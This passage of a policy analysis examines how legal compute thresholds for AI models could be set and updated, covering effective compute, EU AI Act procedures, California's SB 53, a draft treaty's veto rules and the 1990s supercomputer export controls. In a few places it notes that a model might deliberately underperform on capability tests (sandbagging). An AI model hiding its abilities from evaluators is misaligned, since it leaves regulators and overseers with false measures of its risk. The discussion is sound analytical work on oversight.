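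OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under laws such as the EU AI Act, says that it depends on the compute thresholds in those laws and that the Preparedness Framework does not.

The companies had an easier task than a regulator would have. Anthropic could compare a new model with its own previous one, using the same tests and full knowledge of how it had trained both. A law would need a multiplier that means the same thing at every company.

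### Objections to using it in law

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising subject for research, and they expect a threshold set in this unit to need updating less often than one set in raw FLOP. But in 2024 they advised regulators not to use it yet, for practical reasons.

They consider effective compute hard to measure, since researchers had published only a few papers on algorithmic efficiency and disagreed about which measure of performance to use. More papers have come out since, but estimates of yearly progress still differ by more than a factor of ten. Anthropic still had no way to include post-training in effective compute two years after adopting the unit, which also supports the objection.

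A developer can also influence the result by choosing favourable tests, or by building a model that does badly on them while keeping the abilities they are meant to detect. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI now lists sandbagging among the problems it studies, and says it would respond by finding a testing method that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's true ability. Assuming such a limit would raise the model's effective compute count.

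A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure a model's performance until at least part of the training is done. Anthropic's 2023 policy required internal forecasts before each run, but Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of performance highly unreliable. Tracking effective compute during pre-training, as Anthropic later planned to do, gives an earlier warning. But Anthropic had noted in 2023 that a half-trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning will bring out, so a mid-training measurement can be too low.

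A regulator could partly solve this problem by counting twice. Before training, it would multiply the planned compute by an industry-wide index and decide provisionally whether the run is covered. After training, it would count again, using the model's own multiplier instead of the index. This would work for a trigger, because the developer can still do its testing and reporting before release. Under a cap, the second count would come too late to stop a forbidden model from being trained, though it could still lead to penalties or an order to delete the weights.

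The remaining objection is that reporting effective compute could reveal trade secrets. A company that published both 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 10^26 of effective compute would reveal to competitors that its methods were five times as efficient as the base year's. Heim and Koessler worry that such disclosures could intensify competition. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously, since it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about its pace of progress.

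But METR did see the evidence, so confidential access can solve the problem of publication if the company trusts the reviewer. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports similarly see almost everything and publish their judgement, but may not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A regulator could do the same and publish only whether a model was above the threshold. It would still need staff who could check the calculation, and Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had the expertise.

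### Gains that training compute barely registers

An efficiency multiplier for pre-training leaves out much of what now makes models better. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring other improvements in terms of training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

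For example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might score 50 on a test, and fine-tuning that takes another 10^23 FLOP might raise its score to 60. If similar models without the fine-tuning reach 60 only at 10^26 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is tenfold. The raw count rises by 1%, to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

The gain in effective compute from a technique depends on the model and the test. Fine-tuning on mathematics may multiply effective compute by 10 on mathematics problems and add nothing on a history quiz.

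People can apply some of these techniques long after training. If a model has effective compute of 4 × 10^25 at its release and someone later discovers a prompting method worth a factor of three, its effective compute rises to 1.2 × 10^26. Legislators would have to decide whether the developer then acquires new duties for a model it hasn't changed. Anthropic dealt with this in 2023 by classifying a model by what it could do after further improvements costing less than 1% of its training. That margin covers cheap techniques that already exist, but not ones invented later.

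In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three problems for policies based on compute. The first is that some training operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which probably started from the company's earlier GPT-4o, scored 77% on a test of PhD-level science, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, against 50%. The best guess in the essay is that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training.

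DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the same model was tested before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of this training, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

A regulator might try to give such training a higher weight. If 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training makes a model of 10^25 FLOP perform like one of 10^26, each reasoning operation is equivalent to 90 ordinary ones. But the weight would be different for another base model, and close to zero on a test that reasoning doesn't help with. Epoch AI says that researchers poorly understand how the various uses of compute contribute to a model's abilities, and understand even less well how those uses interact. Regulators could deal with better pre-training alone by updating their thresholds from time to time, but developers also keep changing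 the training process itself, so the essay says that simple updates are probably insufficient.

### Deciding which operations to count

The second problem is compute that developers use outside the main training run. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with the stronger GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, though the essay calls this an extreme case. Developers also train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited such graders with much of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Epoch AI notes that existing compute metrics leave them out.

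Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU count by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and exclude particular uses only under clear criteria. This rule covers reasoning training and places the burden of justification on anyone who wants to exclude something, but it can't weight some operations more heavily than others. They also warn that they had little evidence for their guidance. Only DeepSeek, among the makers of reasoning models, had described its methods in detail, so Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

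When a model is trained by distillation, its compute count depends heavily on what "contributes" means. Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens of output from Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the outputs takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the larger model.

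| Operations counted | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 9 × 10^23 |
| Also producing the teacher's outputs | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 4.3 × 10^25 |

Only the last total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU counts the generation of synthetic data but not the training of a parent model, so if the Commission treated the teacher's outputs as synthetic data, it would arrive at the middle figure. Counting the teacher's training would put the student above the threshold, but it would do the same for every student of a large model, even a tiny one that could barely hold a conversation.

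Effective compute avoids this accounting. A student that performs as well as a base-year model trained with 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^25 FLOP, wherever its abilities came from. The same rule applies to models trained with synthetic data or reward models. The regulator no longer has to trace every operation, but it does have to test the student. A student that does well only on the tested tasks will get too high a count.

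The essay's third problem arises after training. Tools such as a web browser or a programming environment can make a model much more capable without any additional training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the company's general model better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. Letting a model reason for longer has a similar effect.

A model has no single level of effective compute unless the law fixes the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed in the test. Anthropic did something like this in 2023, when it budgeted roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's work, for its tests of autonomous abilities. But $1,000 buys more reasoning every year as prices fall, so a fixed dollar budget would raise the effective compute of an unchanged model. A budget in operations would avoid that drift, but a user who paid for ten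 times as many operations would still get more out of the model than its official count implied.

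## Giving an agency the power to reset the threshold

An agency can consider evidence that a formula doesn't account for, such as a sudden breakthrough or a new kind of training. But it can also put off a decision, give in to lobbying or lose a vote. How well this approach works depends on who decides, how soon a decision takes effect and who can block it. The table compares the procedures in two current laws, a draft treaty and the US export controls on supercomputers of the late 1990s.

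| Procedure | Who sets the new value | When it applies | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Normally three to six months after the Commission submits it | European Parliament or Council |
| California, SB 53 | State legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Normally the following January | Legislature or governor |
| Draft treaty, ordinary change | Technical body proposes, Executive Council approves | No fixed time | United States or China |
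| Draft treaty, urgent change | Head of the technical body | At once, for 30 days | United States or China, after 30 days |
| US supercomputer controls, 1997–2000 | President | 180 days after a report to Congress, for the notification level | Congress, by passing a law |

### The European Commission's power

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that changes non-essential parts of a statute without a full legislative procedure. It can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators.

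Under Article 97, a delegated act enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months, and it ends early if both declare that they won't object. They can reject the Commission's threshold but can't replace it with their own. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can block a change.

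The European Commission's *Article 97*, the official text as amended in 2026, also lets the Parliament or the Council revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force stay valid. It requires the Commission to consult experts before adopting an act. The power initially lasts five years from 1 August 2024, according to activemind.legal's *Article 97*, a copy of the text from before the amendment. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this.

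The objection period of three to six months is a tolerable delay. If the threshold is meant to follow the most advanced models, and their training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 when the period ends. If it is meant to hold capability constant, and the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it will be too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The Commission could allow for either change in the number it proposes.

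The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes updates to the threshold as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models, either by changing the value or by adding further thresholds. This suggests that the Commission wants the threshold to follow the frontier, which agrees with Heim and Koessler's reading of the Act.

The Commission has not yet used this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting companies rebut the presumption that their models are risky.

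In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU formally adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 8 July, but Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the November meeting of the AI Board, where national governments discuss the Act with the Commission, and reported no change to the threshold.

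If frontier compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it grew about 33-fold between August 2024, when the Commission received the power, and December 2026. Most of the delay came before the procedure could begin, and a full six-month objection period accounts for only a factor of two in that growth.

The wording of Article 51(3) makes such a delay easy. It obliges the Commission to act when an update is necessary, but it contains no review date and no test for deciding when one is necessary. LexisNexis notes that the Commission may decide when to adopt secondary legislation if the law doesn't specify the timing. The measure at the top of the Commission's list for 2026 was a different one, on the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

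### Correcting mistakes one model at a time

The European Commission can partly compensate for an outdated threshold by making decisions about individual models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

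These powers work best when the threshold is nearly right. Companies can file rebuttals when it is too low, but each one takes staff time, and the company must still meet its duties while it waits for a decision. Designation can cover models that fall below a threshold set too high, but only after someone notices them.

The Commission has few staff to evaluate models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. If the threshold covered 15 models, the unit would have more than two people per model, but if it covered 200, each person would be responsible for five or six models. An outdated threshold therefore uses up the staff time that the Commission would need to correct the threshold's effects.

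Raising the threshold and relying on designation to cover dangerous small models also requires good criteria for systemic risk, and LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave lower priority to work on them. The Commission can still use the criteria already in the Act, but it would rely on them more heavily if it raised the threshold, and it has chosen not to develop them further for now.

### Periodic review or continuous assessment

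In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compare three ways to update the EU's threshold. One links it automatically to the largest training runs. In the other two, officials decide, either at fixed intervals or whenever the evidence justifies a change.

Under periodic review, the regulator would reassess the threshold once or twice a year, after consulting industry and technical experts. This schedule leaves time to study new methods, evidence of risk and the agency's own workload. But companies could time their actions around predictable review dates, and the technology may change a great deal between reviews.

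Under continuous assessment, a permanent expert body would follow developments and could propose a change to the threshold at any point. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this option. They think a permanent staff would notice trends that a committee that met only occasionally might miss, and would build the expertise to judge how efficiency gains affect the threshold. The body could also exchange information with regulators abroad, which would make it harder for companies to escape the rules by moving.

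They acknowledge that such a body would need many skilled people, and rules to keep it transparent and accountable, and that companies could suddenly face assessments they had not planned for. Strategic disclosure is a risk here too, since a company can publicise an impressive result without releasing the model behind it.

Suppose a new method cuts compute needs fivefold one month after a yearly review. A regulator who acts only at the next review waits eleven months, and the EU's objection period adds three to six more, so the threshold is five times too high for 14 to 17 months. If a permanent body assesses progress continuously and drafts a change within two months of the breakthrough, the total falls to between five and eight months. Most of the remaining delay is the objection period, which the body's expertise cannot shorten.

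Continuous assessment lets an agency act at any time, but it also lets the agency wait indefinitely, as the Commission has done since 2024. Erben and colleagues do not dwell on this weakness. A fixed review date at least forces officials to decide something in public. A law could combine the two approaches by letting the agency act whenever it likes but requiring it to publish a decision with reasons every six months, even if it leaves the threshold alone.

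### What the agency would know

The agency's judgement is limited by the information it has. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer notify the Commission when it commits its computing resources to a large training run, from a few days to two weeks before the run begins. By then the developer has finished its small-scale experiments and settled the design. The notification would include the planned hardware, the share of the hardware's peak speed the developer expects to reach, and the expected dates. It would also explain the compute estimate and support it with evidence such as the training recipe and ablation results.

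An agency that collected such notifications for several years could estimate how fast leading developers' methods improve, including methods they keep secret from competitors. An index based on published models misses those secret methods, which is a serious defect. But the notifications come only from developers above the threshold, and a regulator who wants to hold capability constant mostly needs to know about efficient models below it.

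The AI Act also gives the Commission some access to information about models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Providers of general-purpose models, a category that normally begins at 10^23 FLOP, must record how much compute they used and supply the figure on request. The Commission could therefore study models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP without changing the law. According to the Commission, some developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty. For those models, it would have to rely on what the developers publish.

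Nobody can be sure that the figures are right. Uuk reports that three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, saying that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should develop the capacity to check claims about compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold mismatch between a developer's two compute estimates as evidence of non-compliance, so a developer could understate its compute fivefold and stay within the limit. If efficiency triples every year, a fivefold error is as large as about a year and a half of progress, so a few false reports could badly distort the agency's estimate.

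The agency also has to learn whether the models it already covers are dangerous. Erben and colleagues recommend that it raise the threshold if evaluations repeatedly find little risk. They would also require that evidence of significant risk include monitoring after release. A regulator following this advice needs capability evaluations to decide whether the threshold is in the right place, as well as compute figures to decide which models to evaluate.

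### Advice to a legislature

California's SB 53 gives an agency much less power. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can't itself change the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as a state agency could have under the vetoed SB 1047.

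The legislature can ignore the department's recommendation, and even if it agrees, an ordinary California law doesn't take effect until the January after it passes. A threshold recommended at the start of 2027 and adopted that year would normally apply from January 2028. If compute needs halved every eight months, they would fall by a factor of 2.8 in those twelve months. The legislature can act faster by passing an urgency measure, but that requires a two-thirds majority.

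SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can easily determine early on if a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour a simple count of operations over effective compute or capability evaluations, which depend on confidential information or a finished model. The department must also consider the thresholds in federal and international rules, which could slow any change because each government may wait for the others. The law doesn't specify whether the threshold should hold capability constant or follow the frontier, so the same evidence of better training methods could support a recommendation to lower the threshold or to raise it.

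The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same number. It would create a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The US executive order had the quickest procedure of all, because the Secretary of Commerce could update its threshold without asking Congress. But the next president could also revoke the order without Congress, and doing so abolished both the threshold and the power to update it. When legislators give an agency this power by statute, the procedure is slower but harder to undo.

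### Two vetoes over a falling cap

The problem is harder in a treaty, because governments rarely let an international body overrule them on security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most detailed amendment procedure among the proposals for a cap.

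In Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body would propose changes to the cap of 10^24 FLOP and the trigger of 10^22 FLOP, and an Executive Council would make the final decision. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China and could later admit other countries. It would adopt changes only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change.

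The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can act alone if waiting would create a security risk. In that case, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the limits on forbidden research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

If efficiency triples every year, it improves by about 9% in thirty days, so the emergency power lets the Director-General respond very quickly to a breakthrough. It is more troubling that the change can lapse after those thirty days. Suppose efficiency triples each year for two years and the Director-General lowers the cap ninefold, from 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to keep the original capability out of reach. If either country refuses its approval, the cap returns to 10^24. Developers may then train models that perform as well as one that would have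 taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. By Scher and colleagues' figures, this is about twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models they place near the frontier.

A veto over changes to the cap keeps the number fixed, but algorithmic progress allows more capable models to be trained under the same cap. A country that wants looser rules can therefore get them by not agreeing to lower it. The veto also lets countries block any formal attempt to raise the cap.

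One blocked reduction need not do lasting harm, because the Council can make up for it at the next vote, but a long deadlock matters more. If efficiency triples every year, it grows 27-fold during a three-year deadlock. If the draft's restrictions on research held progress to 20% a year, it would grow only 1.7-fold. The treaty can therefore survive long disagreements about the cap only if its research ban works.

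In other parts of the draft, the veto has the opposite effect and favors tighter limits. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, so the country that wants a lower cap could block large runs one by one, even if the other country blocked a formal reduction. Such runs may also use only techniques on an approved list, so a deadlock over adding a new method keeps it out of these runs.

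The veto therefore weakens the cap less than it weakens the lower threshold, at least while one of the two governments is determined to enforce a stricter limit. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need an inspector's approval and aren't restricted to a list of permitted techniques. If efficiency triples annually and the Council can't agree to reduce the lower threshold, an unsupervised run after four years can match one that would have taken 8 × 10^23 FLOP at the start, which is close to the original cap.

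The thresholds also depend on the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s, the draft's limit, would need two years to reach the original cap but about ten weeks to reach one of 10^23 FLOP. Cutting the cap tenfold would therefore make it much more practical to violate on unmonitored chips, unless the Council also reduced the permitted cluster size. The Director-General can change both at once in an emergency, but the Council could later approve one change without the other.

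Changing the default would remove much of the danger. The treaty could let the Director-General's reductions stand unless the Council reversed them by consensus, so either country could keep a lower cap in force. It could also lower the cap on an automatic schedule that only consensus could interrupt. Both options would make the treaty harder to sign, since each government would be accepting future restrictions that it could not stop alone. Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese participation essential to any agreement, so a veto over reductions may be necessary to get both countries to join.

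Article III of the draft also leaves open whether the Director-General may impose the same reduction again after it lapses. If so, the Director-General could keep the cap low by issuing a new order every 30 days. The Council can recall the Director-General, but that also requires consensus, so one country could protect an official whom the other wanted to remove. A final treaty would have to settle whether reductions can be repeated, because the veto would have no force if they could.

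### How the supercomputer threshold moved

The United States has used a compute threshold before, and officials had to keep updating it. During the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s, machines above 195 MTOPS counted as supercomputers. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

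A new system announced in October 1995 sorted countries into four groups. Exporters could sell almost anything to close allies and almost nothing to a few embargoed states. The disputed thresholds applied to a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. For this group, the limit was at first lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
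|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, equivalent to doubling about every eleven months. But it stayed the same for almost four years and then rose in five steps over the next two and a half.

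Officials raised the thresholds mainly because faster computers were becoming ordinary products. Once businesses everywhere could buy a machine of a given speed, a licence requirement cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone. For the 1995 decision, the government relied on a Stanford University study's prediction that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 1998 that the study lacked good evidence for this and that officials had not properly assessed what countries of concern could do with such computers. It made a similar criticism of the 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

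Congress had meanwhile slowed the process down. In late 1997, after American computers had turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, it used the annual defence authorisation act to make exporters notify the government ten days before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the disputed group. The President could raise that level, but only after sending Congress a report on the foreign availability of such computers, their military uses and the effect on national security. The new level took effect after 180 days.

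Because of the delay, the first increase under this rule was already too low when it took effect. President Clinton announced a notification level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, it took effect in January 2000, and within weeks he announced another increase. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000.

At the average pace of those years, a 180-day wait made the notification level about 1.4 times too low. The only harm was that exporters had to file some reports the government no longer needed. The same delay in lowering a cap on AI training would instead let developers lawfully train models that the new cap was meant to forbid. A legislature that wants time to examine an agency's decisions could let reductions take effect immediately and delay only increases.

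The history is a poor guide in other respects. The supercomputer threshold rose as hardware got cheaper, and every increase freed companies from paperwork, so the computer industry lobbied for it. Lowering a threshold to hold capability constant puts new duties on developers who had none. American presidents raised the supercomputer threshold five times in two and a half years, but that is weak evidence that an agency could lower a different threshold even once. The French and German campaign to raise the EU's threshold suggests that the pressure on regulators is still to raise thresholds.

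The evidence was also easier to obtain. Anyone could calculate a computer's rated speed from its specifications, and officials could learn from sales catalogues which machines were widely available. An agency that measures algorithmic efficiency needs to know how developers trained their models, which the leading companies keep secret.

MTOPS, the unit used to set supercomputer thresholds, became unreliable when users learned to link many small machines into one powerful system. The Government Accountability Office found in 2000 that this had made controls on individual computers ineffective. Officials had always been able to change the threshold, but the problem was the unit itself, which the government replaced in 2006. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if developers get more capability from post-training or longer reasoning. The power to add new indicators under Article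 51(3) may then prove more useful than the power to change the 10^25 threshold.

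## Adjusting the threshold without capability evaluations

Adjusting the threshold, whether by agency decision, formula or schedule, requires knowing how much more efficient training has become. Efficiency is performance per operation, so any efficiency index needs a measure of performance. Suppose inspectors read a company's training code and find a method that halves the operations needed to process each token. The threshold should fall by half if the model still learns as much from each token, but stay where it is if the model learns only half as much. The inspectors can't tell which from the code alone, so someone has to train a model with the new method and test it.

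Tying the threshold to the largest training run avoids this problem, but only because such a threshold doesn't try to hold capability constant.

Somebody has to test some models, but regulators can still do without most of what people usually mean by capability evaluations. They can skip tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, if the compute needed for those abilities falls at about the same rate as it does for general ability. They don't have to test every model, because an index describes the whole industry and a sample may be enough. They also don't have to test a model before it is trained, which would be impossible. The index is based on last year's finished models, and the regulator compares the next run's planned compute with the adjusted threshold.

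The table ranks six methods by how much testing they need, from least to most.

| Method | Testing needed | What it detects | What it misses | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule based on past trends | None once the law is in force | Average progress, if the old rate continues | Breakthroughs and slowdowns | Lobbying over the rate |
| Expert judgement | None beyond published results | Public breakthroughs | Secret methods | Selective disclosure |
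| Code inspection with controlled comparisons | Tests of small models that the regulator trains | Savings from new methods, including secret ones | Gains that appear only at large scale | Withholding the settings that make a method work |
| Loss on a secret text | One automatic test per sampled model | Better pre-training, whatever its source | Gains from reasoning training and tools | Submitting a version that predicts text badly |
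| Broad benchmarks on a sample of models | Many tests per sampled model | Most gains, including post-training | Untested skills and unsampled models | Training for the tests, or underperforming on purpose |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Expert testing of specific skills | The abilities the law is meant to control | Dangers nobody thought to test for | Underperforming on purpose, or choosing easy tests |

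Even a schedule relies on tests, because legislators take its rate from earlier research that tested models. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold a year, for example, comes from the losses of 231 models. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some such estimates by close to a factor of ten. If the estimate behind a schedule were that far off, the error would affect the threshold for years.

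An expert panel depends on test results too. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe regular panel meetings as a "low-tech" way to revise a threshold, but point out that the panel would still need some way to choose the new number.

### Comparing old and new training methods

A regulator with access to training code can train small models with an old method and a new one, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. It does not have to test a company's own model, and it can include methods that the company keeps secret from its competitors.

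Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per model. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours at 40% of peak speed, which costs $14 at $2 an hour, so an agency could afford thousands of them. Because the models learned from different texts, Patel and Han compared their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their losses.

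At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 text collection cut the compute needed 12-fold and the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold reduction, but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency improved only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2019 and used this result to update it in 2025. Dividing the threshold by 15 gives 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But the original threshold is a million times the compute of the largest run in the experiment, and the saving may be different at that scale. The next table shows what happens if the saving changes by a factor of only 1.3 with every tenfold increase in compute.

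| Saving as compute grows | Saving at 10^25 FLOP | Correct threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 3.1-fold | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Stays the same | 15-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| Grows | 72-fold | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 23. The experiment could easily miss a trend this weak, because the saving would change by only a factor of 1.7 across the hundredfold range of compute in the experiment, and the uncertainty interval for the combined saving already runs from about 11-fold to 20-fold.

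Patel and Han give reasons why the savings could shrink or grow with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully filtered text, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. The savings from data may therefore shrink with scale. But many changes in model design were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which experiments with small models can't show. Patel and Han think effects of scale are one reason their rate is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, or 729-fold over six years.

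Poor tuning can distort comparisons between training methods even at small scale. Researchers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The best settings differ from method to method, so a careless choice can make an old method look worse than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Researchers had often claimed that a new optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues found that correcting the learning rate alone made a widely used AdamW recipe up to twice as fast. None of the ten alternatives they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

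In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the larger models in such comparisons had poor settings. When they used a more careful rule to adjust the settings to each model's size, three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A regulator who relied on this result would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 7.1 × 10^24 for this one improvement, while one who extrapolated the decline that Wen and colleagues found would keep it at 10^25.

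More thorough tuning helps, and it is practical at small scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, which takes less than an hour on a single chip. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no reliable relationship between size and loss. With 64 the relationship was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models. They recommend small experiments mainly for qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs works better as models grow, but a regulator needs a number.

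A company that wants a high threshold could exploit this by handing over its code but not its best settings, so that the regulator measures too small a saving. Inspectors could ask for the exact settings of the company's real training runs and for its internal comparisons, which it would have less reason to falsify if it made them before anyone asked. Even so, a controlled comparison is more useful for spotting an important new method than for deciding how far to lower the threshold.

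### Loss on a secret text

A regulator can account for every improvement in pre-training, without identifying each one, by testing finished models on text that no developer has seen. The test is automatic and gives one figure, the model's loss. Calculating the loss per byte instead of per token lets the regulator compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

Several studies support using loss as a general measure. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that benchmark scores rise roughly linearly as models encode text more compactly, which is equivalent to having a lower loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports on models of several sizes, trained by stretching a limited supply of text in different ways. The models' benchmark results all fell on one curve when plotted against loss, so models with the same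 loss performed about equally well.

Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that this correspondence holds when a model's size, design and settings change, as long as the training data stay the same. That condition is a problem for a regulator because developers often change their data, and better data accounted for most of the progress in Patel and Han's experiment.

When the data do change, the choice of secret text can decide the result. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two large collections of web text. On a test of conversational question answering, one collection seemed better when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, and the other when they measured it on computer code. *Information Capacity* (2025) ranked open models by how well they compress text, and the order changed across five kinds of text. Using a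 mixture of texts would make the result less arbitrary, but the regulator would have to choose the mixture.

Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) contains an example of how this could affect an index. The study compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The loss was 2.609 with the usual setting and 2.706 with a much higher one. By Qiu and colleagues' calculation, the second version would count as having about half the compute of the first, yet it did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after both were fine-tuned.

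A developer could therefore lower its measured efficiency by choosing settings that hurt text prediction but leave the final product as good or better. Or it could submit a weakened version of the model, so the regulator would have to check that it was testing the one the company actually uses. The test text also has to stay secret. If the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer can copy the text, and the regulator then has to replace it and run some older models on the new text. Otherwise, the regulator couldn't tell whether models had improved or the new text was easier to predict.

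### Broad benchmarks on a sample of models

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would pause all training above a compute cap, reject capability evaluations as the trigger for the pause because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and an advanced model may fail in unforeseen ways. But they would use evaluations to recalibrate the cap. The regulator would run a broad set of general tests and adjust the cap when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed.

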